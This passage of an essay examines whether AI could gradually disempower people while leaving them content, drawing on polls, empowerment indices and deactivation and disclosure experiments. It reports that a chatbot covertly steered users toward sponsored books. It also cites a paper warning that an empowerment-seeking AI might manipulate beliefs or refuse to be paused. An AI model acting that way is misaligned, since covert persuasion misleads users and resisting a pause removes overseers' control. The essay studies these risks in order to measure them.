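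If AI can shape wants on its own, people might become indifferent to how they are governed before they lose influence over it. For example, a town council that had heard from nobody for ten years could abolish its public meetings without protest. The evidence for this is limited. The relationship-seeking chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' experiment made people slightly more interested in AI companionship, which is a much smaller change than becoming indifferent to how they are governed.

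The two processes could also work together. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists how feasible an option seems as one of the things an AI system could alter. If a system convinced people they could never regain control, they might stop wanting it without having to be persuaded that it was undesirable.

### Every culture forms wants

Every culture shapes what people want, so that alone can't make AI-made culture objectionable. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that minds and cultures form each other. Human-made culture also doesn't reliably teach people to value their own influence. Mill, for example, thought that girls' education in his day taught them to accept subjection.

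Anyone who thinks AI-made culture is more dangerous must therefore point to another difference. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that culture has so far depended on people to sustain it. A custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear with them, whereas AI systems could keep a harmful custom going without healthy human communities. They admit that this protection was always imperfect. It also works slowly, so losing it might make little difference for decades.

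Their point about speed is more immediately concerning. People have gradually learned to be wary of spam and social media algorithms, but AI systems could produce and test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them.

People would not necessarily end up content. Guilbeault and colleagues note that minds and culture influence each other in ways that can lead to rejection or revolution as well as stability. They also doubt that anyone can forecast the result. Researchers have used a language model trained on text from one period to predict the arguments that political partisans made in later crises. But Guilbeault and colleagues argue that such predictions become less reliable as language models begin to write and converse within the culture they describe.

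### Who would remember another way of living

A society also contains people who can compare its present with something else. Older people remember the past, foreigners know how other societies do things, and dissenters reject standards that their neighbours accept. A resident who remembers winning an argument with the council can tell the others that this used to be possible.

These people might become less effective over time. Foreigners would offer less of a comparison if every country adopted similar systems, and dissenters would reach fewer people if AI systems filtered out their work. But someone who was 18 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 will be 78 in 2082, so for the next few decades contentment would have to spread among people who remember life before chatbots.

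Young people in the United States object to AI about as much as everyone else, whereas they should object least if people simply accepted whatever they grew up with. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 24 points since 2021. The figure is 59% among people aged 65 and over, and lower in the age groups between. Young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to McClain's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

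This is evidence against quick acceptance, but today's young adults were teenagers or older when ChatGPT appeared, and people who have never known life without chatbots are still small children.

### People are not content now

Recent polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

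The result holds across polls with different wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that all recruited people at random. In every one, more people were negative than positive about AI. In the newest, an Ipsos survey conducted in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

People don't seem to be getting used to AI either. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports answers to a question that the Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. These figures could hide some adaptation if people grew used to old uses of AI while new ones alarmed them.

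There is less evidence from outside the United States. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) mentions a European Commission survey in which younger, poorer and less educated workers were the most afraid that AI would displace them. This resembles Brandt's finding that disadvantaged people do not generally defend the system more than others do.

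So the premise that people do not want the influence they have lost seems false for Americans today, at least where AI is concerned. But people can worry about AI without noticing a loss of influence. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, but gradual disempowerment could happen without either.

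Wanting human control is also different from wanting influence for oneself. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people accept AI for many medical and administrative tasks but generally want a human to review its work. A patient may trust a decision more when her doctor has the final say, but that does not give her more say in it.

People can also lose influence while discontented. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Labow reports that 39% trust neither main party to handle AI well. If governments ignored such large majorities for years, people would have lost influence despite their complaints. They might then become resigned, and pollsters who asked only whether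 they expected anything to change could easily mistake this for acceptance.

### What would have to change for contentment to spread

Many people fear for their jobs, so a society would probably stay content only if those fears proved wrong or people without work still had a good income. Axios reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades. A generous public income could remove much of this fear, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make people depend on the state. The state would depend less on them, because it would no longer rely on taxes from their work. By preventing hardship, the income could also remove one of the main reasons people have to protest.

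People would also have to stop caring whether humans are in charge. The share who want the government to keep AI under human control would have to fall well below 8 in 10, and young people would have to become more accepting than their parents. Using AI more has not had this effect so far. A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, one of the five that Roser compared, found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

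Even a large fall in concern could have an innocent explanation. Suppose that in 2046 only 3 in 10 Americans say human control of AI should be a high priority for the government. The rest might have stopped caring about it, or they might have little left to worry about because Americans won strong laws twenty years earlier.

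## Signs of disempowerment that do not depend on satisfaction

As long as most Americans want people to stay in charge of AI, someone who fears gradual disempowerment can say that governments are ignoring the public. If Americans stop caring, she can say that AI has taught them not to care. If she counts both results as evidence for her theory, no poll could refute it. Polsby made the same complaint about talk of people's "real" interests.

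Complaints and contentment can't both support her theory. If a complaint makes it more likely that a tenant has lost power, then contentment must make it less likely. Suppose she initially thinks a tenant is 50% likely to have lost power, and that 80% of tenants who have lost power are content, compared with 95% of those who haven't. A complaint should then raise her estimate to 80%, and contentment should lower it to 46%. So contentment counts slightly against her theory. It would support her theory only if powerless tenants were content more often than powerful ones, and then complaints would be a sign of power.

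To find out whether people still have power, an investigator needs a sign that could show either that they do or that they don't, and she should decide beforehand which result would show that they do. The sign also shouldn't change just because people have become more or less satisfied.

### Counting what people can decide

The most direct approach is to find out what people own, control and decide. The US government commissioned the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index to do this for its farming programmes and launched it in 2012. The *Instructional Guide on the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013) explains that interviewers question a man and a woman from each household separately about five areas: farming decisions, resources such as land and credit, the use of income, leadership in the community, and time.

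*Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* (Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the index with 12 equally weighted indicators. People count as empowered if they reach the threshold on at least nine. In data from five projects in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mali, 16% of women and 43% of men met that standard.

Suppose Salma, a farmer, is happy to let her husband run the farm. She reaches the threshold for self-confidence, mutual respect at home, rejecting domestic violence, acting on her own values, working hours, freedom to travel and membership of a group. But she has no say over crops or income, owns nothing substantial, has no access to credit or a bank account, and belongs to no influential group. She scores 7 out of 12, so the index classes her as disempowered. If she gained a joint bank account and could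 join in decisions about crops whenever she wanted, she would score 9 and count as empowered, even if she never used the account or joined in.

In their index, Malapit and colleagues count decisions a woman could join if she wanted to, because women don't necessarily want a say in everything. They also give full credit for joint decisions, because both women and men in one Bangladeshi project said it was not good for women to decide alone.

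The index still relies partly on what people believe and feel. Salma might wrongly think that her husband would listen to her. The original version also asked people how satisfied they were with their leisure time, so a woman who had got used to having none could reach the threshold. A separate indicator would show a problem if she worked more than 10.5 hours a day.

The original index also measures why people act as they do. Respondents rate three motives from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). The score is three times the rating for following their own values, minus twice the rating for avoiding trouble, minus the rating for pleasing others. A wife who obeys her husband only because she thinks it is right scores 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 − 1 = 9, the maximum. This part of the index therefore has the same weakness as tests based on whether people approve of what they want.

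Suppose Irene lets an AI assistant run much of her life. An interviewer could ask her who made her last few decisions about money and work, then have her overrule one of the assistant's decisions, move her records to another company, and draw up a budget alone. To measure her influence over the assistant's company, the interviewer would need to know whether complaints from users like her had ever changed anything.

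*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) instead tests how well AI assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting in their environment. It acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, so it doesn't treat popularity as proof of support for agency. But a high score doesn't show that an assistant's users have power, since the company that provides the assistant could withdraw it at any time.

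### Taking an option away or giving it back

Researchers can also change people's options and see whether their preferences change, as in Elster's reversal test. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These users spent more time with family and friends, and their subjective well-being improved. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

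Before the break, people's use of Facebook and the value they placed on it probably overstated how much it benefited them. They might have decided that Facebook was worthless because they couldn't have it, as the fox did with the grapes, but this would not easily explain why they still used it less when they could have it again. They may have learned something from the break, or just lost a habit. If they had gone straight back to their old use and valued Facebook as highly as before, that would have been evidence that their original preference was well informed.

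In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. The two-week group ended up 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI system.

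Two weeks after the experiment ended, the participants who had given up AI were still less lonely than the other group, and they felt more competent and autonomous. But their moods were no better. They reported using AI less than the other group, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference. The experiment suggests that using AI had left people with somewhat less company, but it gives no clear sign that they wanted AI less after a break. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

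Neither experiment measured power over other people or institutions. A researcher could do so by persuading the owner of many blocks of flats to give tenants in half of them, chosen at random, their binding vote back. If these tenants began voting down rent increases and objected when the owner proposed to end the vote, their earlier contentment had hidden a loss they cared about. If hardly any of them voted, even on the rent, that would be evidence they hadn't much minded being without a vote, though they would still have more power than tenants in the other blocks.

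### Asking what people want for everyone

People may choose a product freely and still wish that nobody had it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, in which real money depended on the answers. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. They then asked about a deactivation by all participating students at the same university, which some students would pay for and others would need to be paid to accept.

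| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| To quit when researchers had also asked the others to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| For all participants, including themselves, to quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

These sums show how much users fear being left out. Compared with a campus without TikTok, using it while others do is worth *u* dollars to the average user, and staying off it while others use it is worth *n*. She needs $55 to quit alone, so *u* − *n* = 55. She would pay $24 for everyone to quit, so *u* = −24 and *n* = −79. Using TikTok makes her worse off than if it didn't exist, but being the only one without it would be worse still. The same calculation for Instagram gives *u* = −6 and *n* = −53.

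A company that looked only at its users' behaviour would see that they valued TikTok at $55, but not that many of them were using it to avoid a harm that other people's use had created. These students need not be mistaken about anything, and they can say what they want, but none of them can bring it about alone.

The students might have disliked technology companies in general, so Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, and users put a large positive value on keeping them. A more serious problem is that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The answers also depend on the question. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although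 60% would pay for everyone to quit.

Researchers could ask the same questions about AI at work. Suppose every translator at an agency uses an AI system. Each would want $300 a month to give it up alone, because she would lose work to her colleagues, but would pay $50 for all of them to give it up. In that case, the fact that everyone uses the system is little evidence that they are glad to have it. But this method identifies only people who can still imagine and want the alternative, and a translator who had adapted to the system might no longer pay anything for everyone to give it up.

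### Telling people how a system influenced them

Colburn's test of covert influence is whether a preference depends on the person not knowing what caused it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to running this test on 2,012 people who chose an ebook to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than one in four noticed any steering.

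Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept a book still chose to keep it.

This suggests that most of these preferences didn't depend on secrecy. The chatbot still seems to have had considerable influence, since nearly two-thirds of the people who chose a sponsored book after talking to it would probably have chosen something else after using the search engine. The final choice was also only between the book and a dollar. Someone might prefer the book to a dollar but still want a different book more, so a better test would have let people choose again from the whole catalogue. Some people may also have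 been annoyed at the trick and given up a book they would have enjoyed.

What people learn about the influence matters too. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a campaign chatbot moved people's attitudes to a policy by about 13 points, whether or not they had received a notice that it was an AI system. When the notice also explained that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Many people who trust Irene's assistant already know that it is an AI system, so a test in which they were told only this would reveal very little.

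Researchers should also look at what people do after they learn that an AI has influenced them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosure often changes how people judge AI-generated content more readily than it changes what they select or share. A user might say she trusts her AI assistant less but still let it choose her next job.

### Measuring disempowerment by AI

Figures on how many people use AI, or how much work it does, can't show whether people are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered. Two programmers could both report that AI wrote all their code, even if one decided what the program should do, understood the result and rejected bad work, while the other approved whatever the AI produced.

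The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending human overseers examples they ought to reject. If the first programmer caught 17 of 20 planted errors and the second caught 3, the second would be providing little oversight, however satisfied she was with her job. A commenter objects that this would mostly catch the failures that testers expect, and would miss institutional causes. The first programmer has little control if her company is slow to act on the errors she finds, or ignores them because it fears legal liability.

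Formal measures of empowerment count the outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of how satisfied the person is. In a simple case, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of that number. If tenants can vote for any of eight repair plans, they have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and if the landlord's plan goes ahead whatever they do, they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

This measure can overstate people's power when they don't understand their options. In the LessWrong post's example, an AI system hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. With 1,000 buttons, you would have about 10 bits of empowerment, but you couldn't use the buttons to get anything you wanted. Like Berlin's count of open doors, the measure also needs a way to weight important options more heavily than trivial ones.

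*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores using measures of human power as an AI system's goal. It warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. It doesn't examine people's ability to influence one another's power, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in votes, strikes or protest.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's effect on one person by the wants she had at the start. Its index is the value she could have obtained without the adviser, minus the value she can expect given how she now behaves. Suppose that, by her original wants, Irene could have had a life worth 7 on her own but can now expect one worth 5. The index is 2, even if she now rates her life at 9. But like other scores based on initial preferences, the index would also count it as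 a loss if Irene sensibly outgrew hers. The paper leaves changes in what people want to future work.

None of these measures shows whether people could recover the power they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as the difference between delegation and permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Tomasz, who lent his committee seat to his sister, and a tenant who lost hers for good might have equally little influence today. Sharma and colleagues' study can't show whether lost power is recoverable either, because it measured conversations with Claude, not whether people could take back control of an institution.

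### When the tests come too late

Giving people back an option doesn't always restore their ability to use it. If Irene's assistant offered to return control of her money after ten years, she might refuse because she could no longer manage a budget. A researcher who saw only her refusal would think she had never minded losing control. A fairer test would first teach her to budget again, but it would have to last much longer than two weeks, and some skills may be too hard to relearn.

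Zhao and colleagues expect experiments that introduce people to AI to become harder as fewer non-users remain. Asking users to stop for a while solves part of the problem. But someone who gives up AI for two weeks still lives among people who use it, works for a company that expects her to use it, and reads text it has written. Her experience can't show what life would be like if everyone stopped, which is the question that mattered most to many of the students on TikTok.

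The tests can also change the preferences they measure. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question, and that the question's wording affects the answer. An interviewer who asks Salma whether she would like a say over the crops may give her the idea. If she then wants a say, the interviewer has learned something about what she would want after thinking about it, but not that she wanted it all along.

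An observer also has to be willing to accept that a contented person is right. Suppose Walter gets his vote back, goes to meetings for a year, hears how losing the vote may have changed his mind, and still prefers his evenings at home. He wouldn't want the vote for the other tenants either. Suppose the observer first thought there was a 50% chance that Walter was mistaken about what he wanted, and that a mistaken person would pass each of these three tests 50% of the time, and anyone else 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that Walter is mistaken falls to about 15%. It falls less if a single deep adaptation could make him pass all three. Because the tests are about what Walter wants, they don't measure how much power he has.
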